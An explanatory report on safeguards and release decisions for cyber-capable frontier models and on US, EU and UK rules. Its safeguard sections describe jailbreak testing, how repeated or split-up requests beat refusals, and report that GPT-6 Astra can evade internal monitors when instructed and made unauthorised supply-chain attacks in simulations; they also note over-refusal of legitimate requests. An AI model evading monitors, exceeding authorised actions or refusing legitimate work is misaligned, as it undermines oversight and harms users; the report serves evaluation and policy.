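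Two months later OpenAI added a specialised version for security work. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the limits that researchers set. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first, because of concern that it could make cyberattacks far more powerful in the wrong hands. OpenAI gave the public a restricted general model and a few customers a more dangerous specialised one, much as Anthropic had done with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

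### How developers test safeguards

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, and to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky. While Astra is writing an answer, classifiers monitor its internal activity for signs that it is about to produce something harmful. If they find any, the system pauses the answer until a separate check decides whether to block it. A fast classifier also scans every conversation for dangerous topics and passes suspicious conversations to a slower model, which decides whether the answer breaks the rules. OpenAI reviews accounts that repeatedly cause concern, and can restrict or ban them.

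The simplest way to test such a system is to send it a fixed set of hostile requests and count the refusals. OpenAI had other AI models write requests designed to get past its earlier models. Half of the requests came from a model that had not supplied any of Astra's training data, so Astra couldn't do well on that half just by having trained on that model's attacks. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber requests (95% confidence interval, 88.4% to 94.4%), while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

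These figures are for the model alone, without the classifiers or account checks. They do not measure how often ordinary users get harmful answers, because OpenAI chose requests that were especially likely to work. This choice partly explains GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, since the attackers had practised on earlier models.

Testers also need to measure how much useful work the safeguards stop, because a high refusal rate isn't always good. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model that OpenAI released later in September, refused 87.5% of the same kind of request, while the larger GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's high scores on these tests may reflect a tendency to refuse too much, including legitimate requests.

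Real attackers change their approach after a refusal, so developers also test against opponents that adapt. OpenAI has an attacking model converse with Astra, learn from each answer and try again. Astra gets credit only if it avoids unsafe help in every attempt. Anthropic gave an automated attacker 400 turns to get help with a short offensive task, and let it go back and restart whenever the safeguards blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than earlier public Claude models. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic hadn't yet seen a jailbreak succeed on more complex and realistic ones.

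Developers can also give testers advantages that attackers lack. OpenAI's internal testers could read Astra's reasoning and the rules its safeguards follow. One part of the automated testing used as much computing as running a standard AI chip for about 200,000 hours, or 23 years. The testing found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploit development, and OpenAI then added defences against them. Because the safeguards people use are newer than the ones that failed, they need testing again.

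A jailbreak can make a model much less capable, so testers need to know whether the jailbroken model can still do damage. When a jailbreak gets Astra to give forbidden help, OpenAI measures the model's performance on ExploitBench with the jailbreak in use. Four private firms tested Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. The firms could see which part of the system had blocked each request, which should have made weaknesses easier to find.

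It is hard to know how much comfort to take from a failed search. Anthropic's bug bounty, in which it invited outsiders to attack Fable 5's classifiers, produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. If testers find such jailbreaks at a constant average rate, and finding one would take them T hours on average, their chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is

e^(−1000/T)

This is 5% when T is about 330. The result is therefore reasonably compatible with one discovery per 330 hours of work. At that rate, attackers who together spent 10,000 hours trying could expect about 30 successes.

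The testers' skill matters even more than the hours they spend. One of Anthropic's partners sent Fable 5 harmful single requests about cyberattacks, using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. But such a test mainly measures whether the developer has blocked attacks that are already known. CNAS reported that AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, and Anthropic acknowledged in its launch announcement that the institute had made progress towards a universal one.

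Neither company requires its safeguards to be perfect. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make the remaining ones take so much time and effort that it can catch attackers before they use them at scale. The time it takes to catch an attacker is therefore as important as the refusal rate.

### What an attacker can do with ten tries

If Astra refuses 91.5% of hostile requests, one request succeeds 8.5% of the time. Suppose that an attacker makes ten tries and that each has the same chance of success, whatever happened to the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

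1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

or 59%. The uncertainty in the test result matters here, because the ends of its confidence interval give 44% and 71%. The next table shows how the chance grows with the number of tries. Its last row adds an invented filter that stops 90% of the harmful answers the model would otherwise give.

| Safeguards | 1 try | 3 tries | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone | 41% | 79% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
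| Astra alone | 8.5% | 23% | 59% | Over 99% |
| Astra with the filter | 0.85% | 2.5% | 8% | 57% |

The filter makes each try a tenth as likely to succeed, but an attacker who makes 100 tries with it has almost the same chance as one who makes ten without it. Account checks help by limiting the number of tries. If the developer blocks the attacker after three, the chance of success against Astra alone falls from 59% to 23%. The attacker can open another account, so the limit works best when new accounts are difficult or expensive to get.

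An attack also usually takes more than one answer. If an attacker needs ten forbidden answers and keeps trying until each one comes through, the average is about

10 ÷ 0.085 ≈ 118

tries, of which 108 end in refusals. That gives the developer plenty to notice, provided that it connects the requests. Attackers may spread their work over several accounts, and OpenAI's list of threats includes harmful work that people assemble from separate, individually permitted steps. Those steps might not cause any refusals at all.

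The calculation assumes that tries are independent, which is probably wrong. The 8.5% is an average over different requests. If Astra always complies with a few of them and always refuses the others, repeating a request that has failed will never help. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do much better than calculated, and one who finds a jailbreak that works every time needs only one try for each answer. The filter may also fail on the same requests as the model, especially if OpenAI trained both on similar examples. For biological risks, OpenAI says that it trains refusals and classifiers separately to make such shared failures less likely.

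Monitoring has gaps as well. OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions runs while the agent works, so the agent can do some harm before the monitor stops it. The monitor checks the model's written reasoning as well as its actions, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating thoughts, and can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instruct it to. These findings come mainly from tests that pushed the model to hide, so they don't show that Astra does so in ordinary use, but they are still a reason not to rely on monitoring alone.

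### Anthropic's pause in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which delayed some launches. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring and continued testing.

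Some reports confused the pause on releases, which was to last until the classifiers were good enough, with another delay announced in the same essay. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026) correctly lists the postponed launches separately from the pretraining delay.

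A safeguard that was adequate for one model can be inadequate for the next, even if it works just as well as before. Suppose a developer will accept $100 million of added harm a year. If a model would add $1 billion a year without safeguards, a classifier that prevents 90% of that harm is good enough. If the next model would add $3 billion, the classifier would have to prevent about 97% before the developer released that model.

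In April Anthropic withheld a model because it lacked strong enough safeguards. By November it had safeguards it considered good enough for Fable 5, but not for later models. Rojas notes that Anthropic's delay in training didn't affect the models already on sale, so it mainly meant that customers had to wait longer for better ones. Defenders also had to wait longer for better models. Amodei said the company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

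Amodei's explanation, as CyberScoop quotes it, doesn't include a score for the classifiers or a score they needed to reach. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell how far the safeguards fell short. If the company later releases the models, outsiders also won't be able to tell whether the results improved or the company lowered its standard.

### The case against these decisions

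Many complaints about these releases come from people whose legitimate work the safeguards have blocked. Both companies acknowledge this and say they would rather start with strict safeguards and loosen them as they learn. Anthropic adds that an answer from Opus 4.8 is much better than a refusal. Such an answer is probably good enough for a programmer whose ordinary request triggers a false alarm, but a defender who needs the stronger model to understand a difficult flaw loses the main benefit of the new release.

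It makes sense to start with strict safeguards when a mistake could help many attackers before the developer notices, but this justification weakens the longer the restrictions last. Users could better judge the companies' promises if the companies regularly published how many blocked requests turned out to be legitimate and how long it takes to get vetted access.

Private vetting gives companies a lot of power over who can defend themselves with the best tools. Anthropic chose its first partners itself, and a volunteer who maintains an important program may be less likely to be chosen than a large customer. OpenAI lets organisations and individuals apply for trusted access, though it expands availability in phases and restricts applicants it considers high-risk, including those in certain countries. The companies can reply that someone has to vet applicants if the alternatives are withholding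 these abilities from everyone or giving them to attackers too. Anthropic also says it consults the US government about expanding access to Mythos 5. This may improve the choices, but an applicant the company rejects may still have nowhere to appeal.

Developers also have a financial interest in warning that a model is dangerous. Willison remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz" around it, and a developer can also profit by selling special access to its most capable model. But he thought Anthropic's caution was probably justified, because respected security professionals were reporting a sharp improvement in AI-generated bug reports. Maintainers have since patched bugs the model found, which is better evidence of its ability than any statement from Anthropic about its motives.

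Anthropic's motives for the November pause are harder to separate from the evidence. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the company first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81 billion. Eleven days later, Eadicicco (2026) reported the pause to a general audience in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. New shareholders might not welcome postponed products, which is a reason to take the decision seriously. A critic could answer that a reputation for caution is valuable to a company that sells to banks and governments, and that Amodei was also urging rules that would slow its rivals. Both points can be true, but the decision would be right if the classifiers really were too weak, whatever Anthropic stood to gain. Publishing the test results would therefore be a better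 defence than insisting on good intentions.

The most serious criticism is that the companies assess their own safeguards. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, points to Amodei's admission about Anthropic's long safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A company can therefore leave its worst test result out of a report that is hundreds of pages long.

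Outside tests can produce different results from a developer's own tests, even when the developer has reported its results honestly. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol often tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure and Astra never did. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated security exercises with the cyber classifiers switched off. These included attacks on outside software that the target relied on.

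Both tests measure what a model does on its own initiative, not how much it helps criminals. They exposed the models to different temptations, so both results can be correct. But someone who had read only OpenAI's result would have thought Astra was clearly the safer model. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to its system card that a lack of failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

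Both companies have involved outside organizations. OpenAI hired the four firms that attacked Astra's safeguards, and AISI tested the model before its release. Anthropic has brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and CyberScoop reports that they have "employee-like access" to its models. This is better than a report that the company writes alone, but how much better depends on whether the evaluators can choose their own tests and publish results that the company dislikes.

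### Which evidence supports which release

Some disagreements about release arise because people use one kind of evidence to answer a question that needs another. For example, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's report on the Zero Energy range, covers the models with their safeguards off. The results are strong evidence that Astra needs good safeguards, but they don't show whether OpenAI's safeguards are good enough. The table gives the most open release that each kind of evidence can reasonably support.

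| Evidence | Most open release it supports | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes exploits for hardened software, and nobody has tested its safeguards thoroughly | Internal use, or vetted partners who repair important software | A partner's account or the model itself could be stolen |
| The model alone refuses most of a fixed set of hostile requests | A limited trial with closely monitored users | Attackers can try again and invent new techniques |
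| Skilled outsiders attack the complete system and get little usable help, and account checks catch repeated attempts | General release with safeguards, with exploit work reserved for vetted users | Someone may find a better jailbreak, so the developer must be ready to tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model |
| Records of vetted users show few stolen accounts and little work outside the agreed limits | Wider trusted access | New users may be less trustworthy than the first ones |
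| Months of public use show little misuse and many false alarms | General release with looser safeguards | The developer may have missed some of the misuse |
| Thorough tests with safeguards off show that the model adds little to what attackers already have | General release without cyber safeguards | Better tools may draw more ability out of the model |
| The model still adds little after testers have trained it for hacking and given it better tools | Open weights | Nobody can recall the model if the tests missed something |

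## Whether companies or governments should decide

The company that wants to sell a model usually still judges whether the evidence supports releasing it. President Trump favours this arrangement. When six AI companies signed a safety accord at the White House on 29 September 2026, he told reporters that AI firms should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On this view, developers decide under safety frameworks that they publish and promise to follow.

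In Britain, the government tests models and gives advice but cannot veto a release. Trump's June executive order takes the same approach. A third position is that governments should have the legal power to forbid or pause a release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports this, as does the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The European Union already has this power.

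The Trump administration has acted on all three positions. It praises self-policing and has set up voluntary testing, but in June it used an export-control directive to force Claude Fable 5 offline.

### What the rules require

The table shows the main rules and testing bodies as of early December 2026 and what each means for a model that can exploit software.

| Rule or body | Status | What happens when a model shows offensive cyber ability | Whose threshold | Can it stop a release? |
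|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | In force since 2 June 2026, but voluntary for developers | The developer may give the government early access | The National Security Agency's, which is classified | No |
| US Commerce Department's AI centre | Voluntary agreements | The centre tests the model and advises | None | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | The company monitors the risk, and an auditor checks its controls | None so far | No |
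| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | The developer assesses the risk, publishes a summary and follows its own framework | The developer's | No, but breaking the framework can lead to a fine |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | The developer must assess and reduce the risk | Computing power determines who is covered, with no cyber threshold | Yes |
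| EU Code of Practice | A voluntary way to comply with the Act | The developer must assess "cyber offence" as a separate risk | The developer's | Signatories promise to hold back a model whose risk they find unacceptable |
| UK AI Security Institute | No powers in law | The institute tests the model and may publish the results | None | No |

None of these rules contains a public threshold for the ability to exploit software. The only cyber threshold that a government sets for itself is secret. The laws in California and Europe depend on developers having their own levels, so OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels and their equivalents at other companies matter well beyond the companies that wrote them.

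### Voluntary review in Washington

The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs several agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

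Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* notes that industry representatives had argued that a longer review would slow product releases.

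The Commerce Department's centre, CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The consultancy EY reports that on 5 May the centre announced agreements with several leading developers that give it access to their models before release. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, traces this testing to the Biden administration. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre leads unclassified evaluations, focusing on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The NSA runs separate, secret tests.

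CAISSI is also working on how to measure uplift, and it published draft guidance on 24 November. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft, which is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. The federal government was therefore asking developers for early access to their models before it had a settled public method for measuring how much those models help attackers.

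It is hard to tell how voluntary the review is in practice. On 26 June, two weeks after the directive against Fable 5, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration approved a broad release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without clear authority from Congress.

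OpenAI might have agreed to the request anyway, so this case can't prove the company felt forced. But a request is hard to refuse when it comes from a government that has just taken a competitor's best model offline. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that an executive order cannot create new mandatory rules unless Congress has already granted the power. The government could still use laws written for other purposes, as it did with export controls.

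The September accord added commitments but no legal duties. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to four layers of checks on their models:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber risks.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

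The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, Mascellino reports. Until those standards exist, auditors can check only a company's own controls. A company could also pass the audit and release a dangerous model if its controls detected the danger and its leaders accepted it. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding.

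### What California and Europe require

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish and follow a framework that includes their thresholds for dangerous abilities. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

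The law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out much of the harm people worry about when they discuss uplift. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang uses a model to write exploits and directs each attack itself, the harm seems to fall outside the definition, however large it is. Thousands of ransomware attacks that each cost $800,000 would also be excluded, because no single attack comes near $1 billion.

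Under SB 53's version of the marginal-risk test, information from a model doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if people can already get much the same information publicly from a source other than an AI model. Developers therefore can't justify a new release by pointing to information that earlier models already provide.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk". Its developer must test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties also apply to open-weight models and to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model for testing and to require its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

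The Code of Practice explains how a developer can meet these duties. Its definition of cyber offence includes making sophisticated attacks much easier, as well as automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. This definition is much closer to "uplift" than California's is. But each company sets its own risk levels and decides which are acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must comply with the Act in some other way.

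The penalties also differ. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue could face a European fine of up to 3% of it, or

0.03 × $50 billion = $1.5 billion

while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. For a company of that size, California's fine matters much less than the bad publicity that might come with it.

Britain's AISI has no power to fine anyone or make developers hand over a model. It tests models by agreement with their developers and can warn the public about what it finds, as it did with Astra's attacks on the Zero Energy range. Companies may be more willing to share their models with a body that can't block a release, but AISI could do little if they stopped cooperating because the results became inconvenient.

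### Competition, speed and politics

The main argument against leaving release decisions to companies is that they compete. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warned of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Amodei added in his November essay that even if most companies are careful, one that isn't can put the public at risk. A law covering every developer would address this problem, and careful companies would no longer lose customers to careless ones.

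Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees about the race but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and was preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a good reason not to let Amodei decide when his competitors must pause, but it doesn't weaken Amodei's argument that somebody other than the companies should have that power.

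Companies can reply that they know their models best and can act faster. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra weeks before it had finished deciding whether the model was Critical. Governments can also act quickly. The directive took Fable 5 offline within hours, but the model's return took 19 days. If officials can stop a model within hours but have no deadline for reviewing the decision, a mistake harms users much more than necessary.

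The more serious worry is that officials will use the power for political ends. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, imagines an administration that secretly gives one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election, or holds back a company's model while approving a competitor's in which the president's family has invested. These examples are hypothetical, but the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts when it suspended the company's models. Conner concedes that the suspension may have been legitimate, but nobody outside the government can tell because the evidence and criteria are secret.

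### Secret evidence

The administration reportedly finished the framework for voluntary review in early August and decided not to publish it. In a 9 September letter posted by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition urged Trump to release the framework. The coalition supported the effort to make AI safe but wanted the process to be public.

Officials have some good reasons to keep their tests secret. If they published the tasks, developers might train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would become meaningless. Publishing them might also reveal unfixed vulnerabilities or what the NSA knows about foreign hackers' methods.

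The threshold for review can be public even if the tests are secret. De Mooy compares AI with encryption, where American export rules set the key lengths at which products were controlled, but the government's methods of assessing them stayed classified. Officials could similarly announce that they will review any model that finds and exploits flaws in current browsers without human help, but not disclose which browsers and tasks they use in testing. Developers would then know which capabilities lead to a review before they spent months training a model.

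De Mooy also wants a time limit on each review, published criteria for choosing trusted partners, written reasons, a right of appeal, and yearly statistics on how many models the government has reviewed and what it decided. If the time ran out, the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power to stop it.

That last rule conflicts with OpenAI's approach to Astra, in which the company delayed a model because it couldn't rule out a dangerous ability. If testers need 40 days and the law gives them 30, a developer could release the model under De Mooy's rule but would delay it under OpenAI's approach. Her rule is reasonable for a hosted model, which the developer can restrict later. It is much riskier for open weights, which the developer can't recall if testers find a dangerous ability on day 31.

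De Mooy reports that, days after the June order, the administration told the Commerce Department's centre to stop publishing its model assessments. The centre has since published results for the Chinese models GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so any ban probably applies to American ones. If so, the US government may tell the public more about how well Chinese models can hack than about how well American models can.

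Leaving the decision to companies wouldn't solve the secrecy problem. OpenAI has not named the products that Astra broke into, and Anthropic gave no scores when it said its classifiers were too weak for its next models. Someone who distrusts secret government tests has much the same reason to distrust company tests. But companies in California must publish their thresholds, which the NSA does not do.

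### Rules that stop at the border

American restrictions can't prevent a Chinese company from releasing the weights of a model like Kimi K3. The EU can threaten to fine a foreign developer that does business there, but it can't remove copies that people have already downloaded. Supporters of fast releases conclude that delaying American models mostly hurts defenders.

The cost depends on where the delay falls. Under the June order, the government's 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, so the partners start their repairs later. In the earlier estimate for open-source software, with 100 patches a month and 1.4 months for users to install them, 360 repairs were in place when an equally capable open-weight model arrived after five months. A one-month delay would leave only

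100 × (4 − 1.4) = 260

repairs, or 28% fewer. The loss would be smaller if the government used the month to start repairs itself. The June order sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches, which could do this. The loss would also be smaller if foreign developers learn from the outputs of American models, because a later release would then slow them down too.

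The calculation is a good argument for letting partners start work during the review. It is a weaker argument against delaying a public release, since partners can continue their repairs during the delay. If a model is months ahead of every open one, attackers can also do a lot of damage with it in those months, even if similar abilities will eventually be freely available.

Amodei thinks the United States can slow its own companies without letting China catch up. He would combine domestic rules with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, block China's remote access to data centres, protect model weights from theft, and stop competitors from training on American models' answers. These measures might preserve the American lead, but it would still be unsafe to ignore the open models that already exist.

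### Amodei's proposal for pauses

In a June 2026 essay, Amodei explained that Anthropic had first supported transparency laws, including SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, because rules written too early might miss the real risks. By the time of the essay, he wanted lawmakers to do more. The Decoder reports that he used aviation as the model for a government agency that would inspect AI models before release and could block or withdraw them.

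On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO proposed five principles for a federal law (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test every such model for dangers including cyberattacks, and evaluators with "roughly employee-like access" would work inside the companies. Two further principles would limit how fast AI can improve itself and how fast the whole industry advances.

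The government could stop a company from training a model, using it internally or releasing it. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for these decisions, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". After what happened to Fable 5, Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a process, but so does any other developer.

According to CyberScoop, Amodei would slow the industry by having the government either limit the computing power that companies use for AI research or stop them from training and releasing new models until they have developed matching safeguards. He prefers the second option because it gives companies a reason to build better safeguards, and he suggests that a new law could let CAISSI decide when a pause is necessary. A company whose classifiers were too weak for its next model, as Anthropic's were in November, would then have to wait.

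Amodei opposes a general halt to AI development, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. He would let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies that complied with the federal law could still be sued for harm caused by their carelessness.

CAISI would need to change a lot to do this job. NIST describes it as the industry's main point of contact in government, and its tasks include protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation and securing American dominance of international standards. An agency with those aims may be reluctant to stop an American company's most important product. It also leads only unclassified evaluations, while the June order gives the NSA the decision about dangerous cyber ability, so Congress would have to settle which agency's results count.

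The objections come from opposite directions. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the conservative magazine *National Review*, describes Amodei as asking the government to impose his own rules on all his competitors, and reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports keeping state laws and liability but calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". Some lawmakers had already asked for more in September, including liability laws and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026).

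Other proposals would limit the government's power more tightly. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider letting the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a vote in Congress to overturn the decision. These safeguards would address much of the worry about political misuse, though a court would need access to the classified evidence to review a restriction properly.

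OpenAI's own blueprint for a federal framework also calls for independent oversight. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that the blueprint's most important requirements, such as severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, depend on prerequisites it doesn't state. Amodei's plan may have the same problem. A law can require a pause until safeguards are good enough, but people must first agree on how to measure them, and the government's guidance on measuring uplift is still a draft.

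The president could also veto any such law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto anything they passed. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house, which would require many Republican votes.
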